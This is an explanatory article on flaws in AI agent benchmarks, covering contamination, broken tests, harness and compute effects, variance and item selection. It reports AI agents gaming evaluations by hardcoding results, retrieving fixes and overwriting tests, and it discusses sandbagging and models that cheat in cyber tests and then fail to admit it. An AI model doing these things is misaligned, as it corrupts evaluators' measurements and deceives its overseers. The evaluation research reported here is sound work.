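OpenAI also found signs of contamination, first in its own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 items that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Its tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly call for. Knowledge from training made this unfair item solvable for GPT-5.2, whose written reasoning stated that Django had added the parameter in about version 4.1.

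To search more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every item in the benchmark. GPT-5 received the item's ID, description, original fix and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out what the other model remembered. It could change its approach after each answer. A judge model rated how much specific information each answer contained. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the information in its questions.

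All three models reproduced details of some items, but some of the published examples are stronger evidence than others that a model had seen the fix. Given only the ID of an item about usernames in Django, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix down to the line numbers, which is hard to explain unless it had seen the fix. GPT-5.2 received part of a description and recalled the condition that the fix had added, including a check for a missing password that the excerpt didn't mention. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, although GPT-5.2 put the condition a few lines too early. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word from Astropy, an astronomy library. But the fix deleted those lines, so they were already in the public code, and Opus may have remembered the library rather than the fix.

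A comparison with other code helps rule out that explanation. The benchmark paper *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which frontier models reproduced SWE-bench fixes far more often than they reproduced similar code from outside the benchmark. Neither method shows how often a model relies on its memory during a normal run.

Anthropic checks the fixes its models submit for signs of memorisation. *SWE-bench*, a page on Hugo Bowne-Anderson's website, summarises the method from the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview. An AI auditor estimates the probability that the model memorised each fix. It looks for copied code and comments, and discounts similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removes the suspicious items from every model's score. At the reference threshold, this removed 8 to 15 percent of items, and Mythos Preview's lead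 over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. Copying therefore doesn't explain most of the lead. But the method could miss cases where a model has memorised only a name like `edit_only` and writes the rest itself.

An agent can also look up the fix during the test, because the fix is in the project's later history. Epoch AI deletes that history from the test environment and blocks internet access.

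### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

After the first audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro. Deng, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI designed this benchmark to avoid both contamination and unfair tests (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). They took the public items from projects with "copyleft" licences, whose conditions on reuse they expected to discourage AI companies from training on the code. Human experts rewrote the descriptions and added a list of requirements based on the tests. Where the tests expected particular function names, the experts gave those names to the agent. Under this rule, the description of pylint-4551 would have mentioned `get_annotation`.

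In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that these precautions were not enough. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public items and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated each flagged item several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher decided whether it was broken. This agent-assisted review judged 200 items broken (27.4 percent of the public set). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged item, and their review judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

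Many of the faults were the same as before. Some tests were too strict, and some descriptions left out requirements that the tests enforced. Other descriptions were misleading. In one item from the OpenLibrary project, the description asks for one space but the hidden test expects two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A fourth group of items had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

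### Why scores exceed the honest maximum

The top score on the public set of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, although no model could score above about 70 percent if all the broken items were unsolvable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports the 80.3 percent, along with 95.5 percent on SWE-bench Verified, where the same assumption would limit scores to 83.6 percent. The table shows the minimum number of broken items a model must have passed to reach its score, assuming it solved every sound one.

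| Benchmark and count of faulty items | Maximum without faulty items | Reported score | Faulty items passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, 82 of 500 | 83.6% | 95.5% | about 60 |
| Pro, agent-assisted review, 200 of 731 | 72.6% | 80.3% | 56 |
| Pro, OpenAI's estimate, about 219 of 731 | 70.0% | 80.3% | 75 |
| Pro, engineers, 249 of 731 | 65.9% | 80.3% | 105 |

Weak tests explain part of the excess on Pro. If a description asks for a feature that works in three situations and the tests cover only one, an agent can pass by handling only that one. Weak tests were the main fault in 4.1 percent of the benchmark (about 30 items) according to the agent-assisted review, and in 9.4 percent (about 69 items) according to the engineers. Counting these items as solvable raises the maximum to 77 percent using the review's figures and 75 percent using the engineers', both still below 80.3 percent.

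If the auditors were right, models must therefore have passed some items that seemed to require hidden information. A model that saw the project's later code in training may know which name the tests import or how many spaces they expect. OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in Pro than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word, but it made that check in February, months before Mythos 5 came out. A model could also infer the missing requirement from the project's conventions, which is a useful skill, but its score would be the same either way.

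The auditors may also have been too harsh. A separate audit of the whole set, reported in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15 to 24 percent of the items unsolvable. If 15 percent are unsolvable, the maximum score would be 85, so a score of 80.3 would need no special explanation.

### What an audit of failures misses

The audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only items that o3 tended to fail. This made it well suited to finding tests that reject correct fixes but poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong ones, because the model is more likely to pass an item with a weak test. The figure of 59.4 percent therefore can't be applied to the other 362 items, and the benchmark as a whole has at least 82 faulty items. In the audit of Pro, the filter screened all the items, but the engineers reviewed only those it had flagged, so their count leaves out any faults among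 the other 445.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that agents had passed 5.2 percent of the items in SWE-bench Verified with incorrect fixes. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among them. Some of the rejected fixes had poor style, but others broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike a human programmer, had no chance to respond to comments.

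METR found much less evidence of tests that were too strict. Its maintainers reviewed failed fixes for 27 issues and found an acceptable fix for only one issue. With so few issues, the 95 percent Wilson interval is wide, at about 1 to 18 percent, but it is still far below OpenAI's 59.4 percent. The results probably differ because OpenAI picked items that a strong model kept failing, while METR's failures included many by weaker models on fair items. METR also counted a failed fix as valid only if a maintainer would merge it, which is a higher standard than solving the issue.

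Zhu and colleagues drew on such problems to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for people who build or use tests of AI agents. It separates task validity from outcome validity. Task validity means an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means the grader reports a success if and only if the agent completed the task. Pylint-4551 lacks outcome validity because its tests reject correct work. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

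Several of the faults let an agent score without doing the work. In the airline part of τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, 38 percent of the tasks are impossible by design, and the right response is to leave the booking database unchanged. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38 percent, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. In SWE-Lancer, another programming benchmark, the tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password and score 100 percent. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, varied the numbers in its test inputs but not their shape or memory layout, so it overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

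Errors can also lower scores. OSWorld tests agents that operate a computer, and 13 of its 46 browser tasks stopped working properly when the websites changed. This reduced one agent's score on those tasks by 28 points.

The checklist includes investigating suspicious successes as well as suspicious failures. Zhu and colleagues applied it to CVE-Bench, in which agents attack vulnerable websites. In trial runs, agents always succeeded at one type of attack, which requires making the website contact a forbidden server. The agents could contact the server themselves, and closing this shortcut lowered success rates by 10 percent. For another type of attack, the grader only searched a log for the command SLEEP, so an agent could pass by writing it anywhere in a database query. That mistake had raised scores by 32.5 points.

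### Private, fresh and hand-built items

Keeping items private makes it harder for them to get into training data. The company behind a benchmark such as *ExpertCrowd-SWE* can also have experts write new tasks, so that no public solution exists. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, 76 of the 100 tasks are private. SWE-bench Pro has 858 private items from other open-source projects and 276 from the code of startups. Deng and colleagues report that GPT-5 solved 41.8 percent of the public items but only 15.7 percent of the startup ones. That gap could come from contamination or harder code. The 858 private open-source items would make a better comparison because they mirror the public set. The main drawback of privacy is that outsiders can't inspect the items for faults like the one in the public item pylint-4551, so they have to trust the benchmark's owner.

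Fresh items, which evaluators collect after a model's training data ends, can stay public. *SWE-rebench* (2025) uses an automated pipeline to gather programming tasks and has 294 from 169 projects. Automation keeps the cost down, but the tests still come from programmers who were checking their own solutions, so the old faults can recur. The supply of fresh items may also be small. For the mathematics benchmark ArxivMath, Anthropic avoided contamination by using only the problems from March and April 2026, which left 71. At an accuracy of 78.5 percent, one run on 71 problems has a standard error of 4.9 points. Evaluators also have to keep replacing the items, which makes scores from different years harder to compare.

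A more expensive approach is to ask whether a project's maintainers would merge the change. FrontierCode, from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, tries to automate that judgment. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers write the grading criteria for tasks from their own projects. Some criteria are "blockers", and a change that fails any of them scores zero. A change that passes them all is scored on a weighted list that also covers qualities such as readability. An AI judge assesses some of these qualities. A model can adapt the tests to the names the agent chose, which avoids the fault in pylint-4551. The agent's own tests must fail on the old code, which shows that they detect the problem. Each task's author also checks the grading by trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution and to fail with a good but unusual one.

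Cognition, which developed FrontierCode, says that it makes 81 percent fewer grading errors than SWE-bench Pro, based on its own analysis. The tasks are private. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of the 150 tasks in the first version, or more than 6,000 hours in total, which is about three years of full-time work for one person.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) came out in October with larger tasks and 43 percent more blockers. It also tests whether agents fix problems that the instructions only imply, such as the same bug in neighbouring code. In 80 percent of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because reviewers had found mistakes in the original. At launch, eight models scored between 17.7 and 45.5 percent, while the same models had scored between 43.9 and 54.6 percent on version 1.1.

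Judging code by maintainers' standards brings back some of the subjectivity that automatic tests were meant to avoid. When METR showed maintainers the original human fixes, which their projects had already merged, the maintainers accepted only 68 percent. One FrontierCode task requires a new function that prints warnings. Lu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The output was identical, but the change failed a blocker because a later edit to the function could separate the lines. An evaluator who wants to know whether the code works would call that criterion too strict, but a maintainer who has to look after the code for years might insist on it.

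## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: what changes an agent's score besides the model

Two agents' scores may not be comparable even when the test items are sound and the grading is fair, because each score also depends on the agent's harness, its computer and how much text it is allowed to use. Leaderboards often print only the model's name next to the score. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) varied the model, the harness and the benchmark in one study to find out how much factors besides the model matter.

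The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) has nine benchmarks. In three, agents use the web, and in another three they do scientific work, such as reproducing a published paper's results. Two test programming, and the last is the airline part of the customer-service test τ-bench. HAL covers nine models, all now more than a year old, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and the much cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash. Kapoor and colleagues carried out 21,730 runs for about $40,000, or $1.84 per run, and published all the traces. A single benchmark can take weeks if the runs are done one at a time, so they spread the work over hundreds of virtual machines, which cut the time to hours.

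Before HAL, researchers had tested four or more of these models in the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks. In many published comparisons, therefore, the harnesses differed as well as the models.

### Accuracy against cost

Kapoor and colleagues plot each agent's accuracy against its cost and draw a line, called the Pareto frontier, through the agents that give the best accuracy for the money. The line also accounts for splitting tasks between agents. For example, if one agent costs $1 per task and solves 20 percent of tasks, and another costs $5 and solves 40 percent, sending half the tasks to each costs an average of $3 per task and solves 30 percent. A third agent that costs $3 and solves 28 percent therefore falls below the line.

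On average, fewer than a third of the models were on a benchmark's frontier. Opus 4.1, the most expensive at $15 per million input tokens, was on it for only one of the nine benchmarks. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, GPT-5 solved 30 percent, while o4-mini solved 27 percent at about a fifth of the cost. Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.10 per million input tokens, was on the frontier most often, for seven benchmarks, but this doesn't mean it solved many tasks. The frontier starts at zero cost and zero accuracy, so it always includes the agent with the most accuracy per dollar.

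Prices also change quickly. The price of o3, for example, fell 80 percent after its release. Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for one benchmark when Kapoor and colleagues measured cost in dollars, but for three of eight when they counted tokens. A leaderboard that publishes token counts lets readers redo the comparison at current prices.

An evaluation cost an average of $13 on ScienceAgentBench and more than $450 on Online Mind2Web, where agents operate websites. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that evaluating Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web would cost about $20,000, half of what they spent on the whole study, and left that evaluation out.

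The Holistic Agent Leaderboard also tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher level gave equal or lower accuracy. The abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties. Accuracy rose in the other 15 comparisons, which is close to what chance would produce if the setting made no difference. For the Claude models, the high level meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the result doesn't settle whether much more reasoning would help.

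### What the traces revealed

To study how agents reached their scores, Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a tool in which language models search traces for behaviour that an evaluator describes. They analysed 1,634 traces from three benchmarks, and others from τ-bench.

Some successes were not genuine. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, agents found the benchmark's answers online. On two scientific benchmarks, agents sometimes wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests. A harness in the official τ-bench code gave the agent worked examples, some of which were items from the benchmark itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results.

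Other problems lowered scores. AssistantBench instructs agents not to guess, and Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right answer but didn't submit it because it was uncertain. In about 40 percent of failed tasks on the three benchmarks, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. These obstacles didn't necessarily cause the failures, since agents can often work around them.

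The traces also show differences between failures that get the same score. On a web benchmark, an agent scores zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a customer's credit card number. On flight-booking tasks, some agents paid with the wrong card.

Agents that checked their work were between 13 and 87 percent more likely to succeed. Checking may have helped, but stronger models may also check more often, or easy tasks may be easier to check. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed a sample of the traces that Docent had flagged, so they could find false alarms but not cases that Docent had missed.

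A later audit found far more copying than HAL did. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer 2.5, examined traces from SWE-bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the existing fix rather than working it out in 63 percent of its successful runs. When Cursor closed off each project's later history and restricted internet access, its score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and Composer 2.5's score fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent.

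Opus's score fell less than one might expect from the 63 percent. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of its original score, but it lost only 14 points, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of those items without looking up the fixes. If OpenAI's lower counts of broken items are right, a model could score at most 70 to 73 percent on SWE-bench Pro without passing any broken items. Opus's new score is close to that limit, so retrieval during the test may explain many of the scores above it.

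### The harness

HAL includes a general-purpose harness that works on several benchmarks, and harnesses that other researchers built for particular benchmarks. On two benchmarks, the same models were run with both kinds. The specialised harness scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming. If the harnesses were equally good and the comparisons independent, the specialised one would win at least 9 of 12 about 7 percent of the time, and at least 11 of 12 about 0.3 percent of the time. The evidence that the specialised harness is better is therefore much stronger for SWE-bench. The general-purpose harness cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

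A harness can also suit one company's models better than another's. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better in the Browser-Use harness, and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. A leaderboard that used only Browser-Use would favour Claude, even though every model had the same harness.

Kapoor and colleagues report that one agent cost $171 on this benchmark and another cost $1,577, with accuracy only two points apart. But the cheaper agent was GPT-5 in SeeAct and the more expensive one was Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use, so the model may account for much of the difference in cost.

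Evaluators can give every model the same harness or give each model its best one. Epoch AI notes that measuring frontier capabilities requires leading products such as Claude Code, but that choosing a harness involves trade-offs, especially in reproducibility. A shared harness seems better for studying what changed between two models. Someone assessing a dangerous capability should use the best harness available, because a malicious user would.

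### Memory limits and crashes

An agent that writes and runs programs can fail because its computer runs out of memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line, didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6 percent of tasks were failing because of faults in the computing setup. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory for each task, and Anthropic's system stopped any task that exceeded it even briefly, while the official leaderboard's system lets tasks go over for a short time.

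The engineers then ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six different resource limits. Setup problems caused 5.8 percent of tasks to fail under the strict limit, 2.1 percent with three times the recommended resources, and 0.5 percent with no limit. The success rate rose by 6 points in total from the strict limit to no limit. It hardly changed between the strict limit and the tripled one, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Between the tripled limit and no limit, it rose by almost 4 points while setup failures fell by only 1.6, so more than half of that gain must have come from something other than fewer crashes. With more memory, the agent could try approaches that were impossible before.

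One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to fit a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, and under a strict memory limit the machine runs out of memory before they write any code for the task. Others code the math themselves with basic tools, which uses much less memory. Both approaches are reasonable, so the memory limit partly determines which model looks better at statistics.

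The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran each of 227 problems ten times, and increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points. The engineers also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when many people are using it, but they didn't measure this.

Anthropic recommends that benchmark designers specify two amounts of memory for each task: a guaranteed amount and a higher limit at which the system stops the agent. The two should be close enough that scores at each differ only by noise. Until evaluators document and match their setups, Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points. That threshold comes from Anthropic's experience with its own models, mostly on one benchmark, so other benchmarks may need a different one.

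Technical problems can also remove items from a test. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. The missing 23 are 4.6 percent of the benchmark, which is larger than many of the score gaps between models ranked next to each other.

### Token budgets

Evaluators usually stop an agent after a certain number of tokens or steps. This limits costs but also cuts off runs that would have succeeded later. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied this with the security company Irregular in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each run had a budget of 50 million tokens, and the harness summarised earlier work so the agent could continue past the amount of text it can read at once. About 8 percent of AISI's cybersecurity tasks were solved only after the budget rose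 from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 3 points, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per run, a little over four doublings, adds about 13 points. Gaining another 13 would take a billion tokens per run.

The average run at the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10, and none cost as much as $60. At that average, five runs on each of 71 tasks cost about $3,550 for one model. Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. This cost falls at first as the budget grows, then rises when most of the extra tokens go to runs that will never succeed. AISI suggests looking for the budget where it is lowest. That helps someone judge whether an agent is economical to use, but it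 can miss rare late successes. If runs cost $2 each and 20 percent succeed at a small budget, a success costs $10. If runs cost $10 each and 28 percent succeed at a large budget, a success costs about $36, but only the large budget reveals the additional 8 percentage points.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended the work to other fields. They ran six models on five benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, and added earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests. The budgets were 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. A model could submit up to 999 answers to a task. In one version of the experiment, it received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was right, and in the other it didn't.

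Scores kept rising well beyond the usual token budgets on FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small budget can understate the progress from one generation to the next. AISI's companion article, *More compute, more capability*, puts the gain from ten times as many tokens at about 25 percent on the programming benchmarks. For cybersecurity, AISI estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it 80 percent of the time. For the strongest models, this length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks more tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program.

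These results are compatible with HAL's finding on reasoning effort because the two come from different measurements. HAL changed a setting that affects how the model works from the start, which can make it perform worse. AISI's curves for right-or-wrong tasks count the successes up to each point in a run. When the run ends at the first right answer, a larger budget can only add successes, so the curve never falls.

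Telling a model whether its answer is right also makes the task easier. With 999 submissions, it could solve any multiple-choice question by trying every option, so McFadyen and colleagues left such questions out of Humanity's Last Exam. Their highest scores are a good guide to performance on tasks where users can recognise a right answer, but not on medical questions, where a patient can't try 999 answers. The scores are still a lower bound on capability, because the methods were deliberately simple and not adapted to each benchmark.

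Large token budgets make repeated runs expensive. On SWE-bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues gave each model ten runs on each of 100 tasks, with up to 30 million tokens per run. That allows up to 30 billion tokens per model, twelve times what HAL used in total, although many runs end early. AISI is trying to predict high-budget scores from cheaper runs. Using fewer tasks also saves money, as the next section describes.

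### Chance, and what makes an agent reliable

An agent's score changes from one run to the next even when the whole setup stays the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses. With a single run per item, the score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. By the variance formula from the GPQA-Diamond example, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 items means unlimited repetition would reduce the score's variance by a factor of at least 1.8. The median factor for the short LeetCode programs was only 1.34, so repeated runs reduce variance more for these agents.

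For users, this variation is a problem in itself, because an agent that handles a request correctly today may fail at the same request tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. They use "reliability" for a property of the agent, not of the evaluation. Their twelve metrics fall into four groups:

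| Group | Metrics | What evaluators compare |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, choice of actions, order of actions, resources used | Repeated runs of the same task |
| Robustness | Technical faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Accuracy with and without the disturbance |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | The agent's stated confidence and its actual result |
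| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of violations | The trace and a list of rules, with an AI judge |

An agent that reports 70 percent confidence on every task and solves 70 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but it can't discriminate, because users can't tell from its confidence which tasks it got wrong. The Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between confidence and result, depends on both calibration and discrimination.

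Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 of the 50 tasks in the airline part of τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which earlier researchers had found errors. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. Further runs used five rewordings of the instructions, changed data formats, or simulated faults that occurred with a probability of 20 percent.

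The main finding is that over 24 months, reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and almost not at all on GAIA. Agents often failed on tasks they had solved in another run. They usually chose similar actions each time but in a different order. Most models handled technical faults well, but many were sensitive to a simple rewording of the instructions. Recent models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, although on GAIA their confidence didn't become noticeably better at separating successes from failures.

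The overall improvement looks small partly because of the scoring. The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Most models already had nearly perfect scores for handling technical faults and changed data formats, so two of the three robustness metrics had little room to rise. The progress on safety doesn't count towards the overall score, because Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the average so that good average behaviour wouldn't hide a rare disaster.

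The consistency metric also depends on accuracy more than it seems to. If p is the share of runs in which an agent solves a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

A task's consistency is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The average over all tasks equals 1 − 4W, where W is the within-question variance. An agent that solves 5 percent of tasks on average can't vary much between runs, so its consistency is at least 0.81, while an agent that solves half of them can score anywhere from 0 to 1. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task. Some of the smaller models may just have failed more consistently. An earlier preprint of the study miscalculated consistency, so the 2026 conference version is the one to use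 for figures.

Rabanser and colleagues used one harness per benchmark and set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it. They acknowledge that the temperature setting may make agents look more reliable than they would be in practice.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average score doesn't tell a user how often an agent succeeds at least once in several runs, or how often it succeeds in all of them. Researchers call these measures pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of runs. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

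pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

With p = 0.8 and five runs, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97 percent. The chance of five successes is 0.8⁵, or 32.8 percent. On a whole benchmark, both numbers depend on how the agent's chance of success varies between tasks. The table compares three imaginary agents that all average 80 percent.

| Agent's chance of success | At least one of five runs | All five runs | Outcome consistency |
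|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 99.97% | 32.8% | 0.36 |
| 100% on 60% of tasks, 50% on the rest | 98.8% | 61.3% | 0.60 |
| 100% on 80% of tasks, 0% on the rest | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |

A programmer who can test each answer and discard the bad ones should prefer the first agent, which nearly always produces a good answer within five attempts. An airline that lets an agent issue refunds without supervision would probably prefer the third, because staff can learn which requests that agent can't handle. For a dangerous capability, pass@k is usually the relevant measure, since an attacker may need only one success.

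Evaluators can estimate both measures from the runs they already have, but raising the observed success rate to the kth power overestimates pass^k on average. Suppose an agent solves a task in 8 of 10 runs. Of the 252 ways to choose five of those runs, 56 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 22 percent. Raising 0.8 to the fifth power gives 33 percent. Counting combinations gives the right answer on average, while the power formula treats 0.8 as the agent's exact chance of success, which ten runs measure only roughly.

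### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators can choose the harness, memory limit and token budget in advance, but the model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. AISI reported on this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

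The 96 percent shows that the model considered whether it was being tested, not that it reached a conclusion or changed its behaviour. Interpreting the figure would also require a comparison with ordinary use, because if the model wondered about tests just as often while helping real customers, its suspicion wouldn't indicate whether it was in a test.

The effect of awareness on a result depends on the kind of test. In a test of conduct, a model may behave better than it would elsewhere. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that in a capability test, the worry is that the model will deliberately underperform to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model recognises a capability test but still tries its hardest, its score is accurate. The 96 percent is therefore not evidence that Mythos 5.2's capability scores are too low, but it means evaluators can't rule out sandbagging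 by assuming that the model didn't notice the test.

Another figure, closer to actual behaviour, comes from automated audits of the model's conduct in which Anthropic examined its internal activity. An AI judge found that awareness of the test had influenced a concrete choice in 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of this influence. The objection is fair, because the percentage alone doesn't show whether a result is too favourable. The audits also tested conduct, so they don't show whether the model held back on difficult tasks.

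AISI found that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when instructed to, which is different from doing so unprompted.

The evidence on detection is mostly indirect. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* deals with the opposite problem, models that break a task's rules and score too high. Every model AISI checked for cheating tried it in some cybersecurity runs. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they didn't consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI therefore uses both an AI monitor and human review to check the traces before it publishes capability results.

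Sandbagging is probably harder to find in traces than cheating. Cheating usually leaves a forbidden action in the trace, but a deliberately wrong answer can look like an ordinary mistake. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Evaluators could test a detection method by instructing some models to underperform, mixing their traces with those of models that did their best, and counting how many of the underperforming models the method identifies. Even a method that did well might miss models that underperform without instructions, because they may do it differently.

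## tinyBenchmarks and adaptive tests: ranking models with fewer items

Using fewer items makes an evaluation cheaper but widens its margin of error. Since 2024, researchers have reduced this loss of precision by using the answers other models have already given to the same benchmark. Those answers show which items are hard and which ones models tend to get right or wrong together. Evaluators can use this information to choose which items to give a new model and to estimate its results on the rest.

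### Estimating a full score from 100 items

In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used 100 items to estimate models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 items in 57 subjects. The average error was about 2 percentage points. They had the right and wrong answers of 395 models from a public leaderboard, and used three quarters of the models to choose the items and the rest to test the method.

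The first step is to describe each item with a list of numbers. In the simplest version, the list records which models got the item right, so two items have similar lists if the same models tend to solve both. Maia Polo and colleagues preferred to use estimates of the item's difficulty and the abilities it requires. A standard clustering program then sorts the items into 100 groups, and the item nearest the centre of each group goes into the test. Its weight is its group's share of the benchmark, so an item from a group of 280 counts for 2 percent of the score.

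A new model answers the 100 items, which gives two estimates of its full score. One is the weighted average of the 100 results. For the other, the evaluators estimate the model's ability from its answers, calculate its probability *p* of solving each remaining item, and combine real and predicted results:

score = (right answers + Σ *p* over the untested items) / all items

The weighted average is noisy when the test is short. The second estimate varies less, but it is biased if the statistical model behind it is wrong. The final estimate is a mixture that gives the weighted average a share of

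λ = bias² / (variance + bias²)

Here "bias" means the bias of the second estimate, which the researchers measure on held-out models, and "variance" means the variance of the weighted average. As the test gets longer, this variance shrinks and λ approaches 1.

The error stayed within 4 points for all but one of 99 test models. The method needs 140 times fewer items than the full benchmark, but most of that saving comes from accepting a 2-point error. For a model that scores 65 percent, 100 random items would give an average error of 3.8 points, and about 360 would bring it down to 2. The method therefore needs between three and four times fewer items than random sampling.

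### How informative an item is

Most of these methods use the two-parameter model from item response theory. It adds one quantity to the ability-minus-difficulty model that the NIST researchers used:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

As before, θ is the AI model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The item's discrimination, a, is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 2, a model whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty solves it 88 percent of the time, and a model one unit below solves it 12 percent of the time. If a is 0.5, the figures are 62 and 38 percent, so a right answer is much weaker evidence of ability.

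An item's information measures how much one answer to it narrows down θ. If θ rises slightly, p rises at a rate of a·p(1 − p). Chance gives a single answer a variance of p(1 − p). Squaring the rate and dividing by the variance gives

I = a²p(1 − p)

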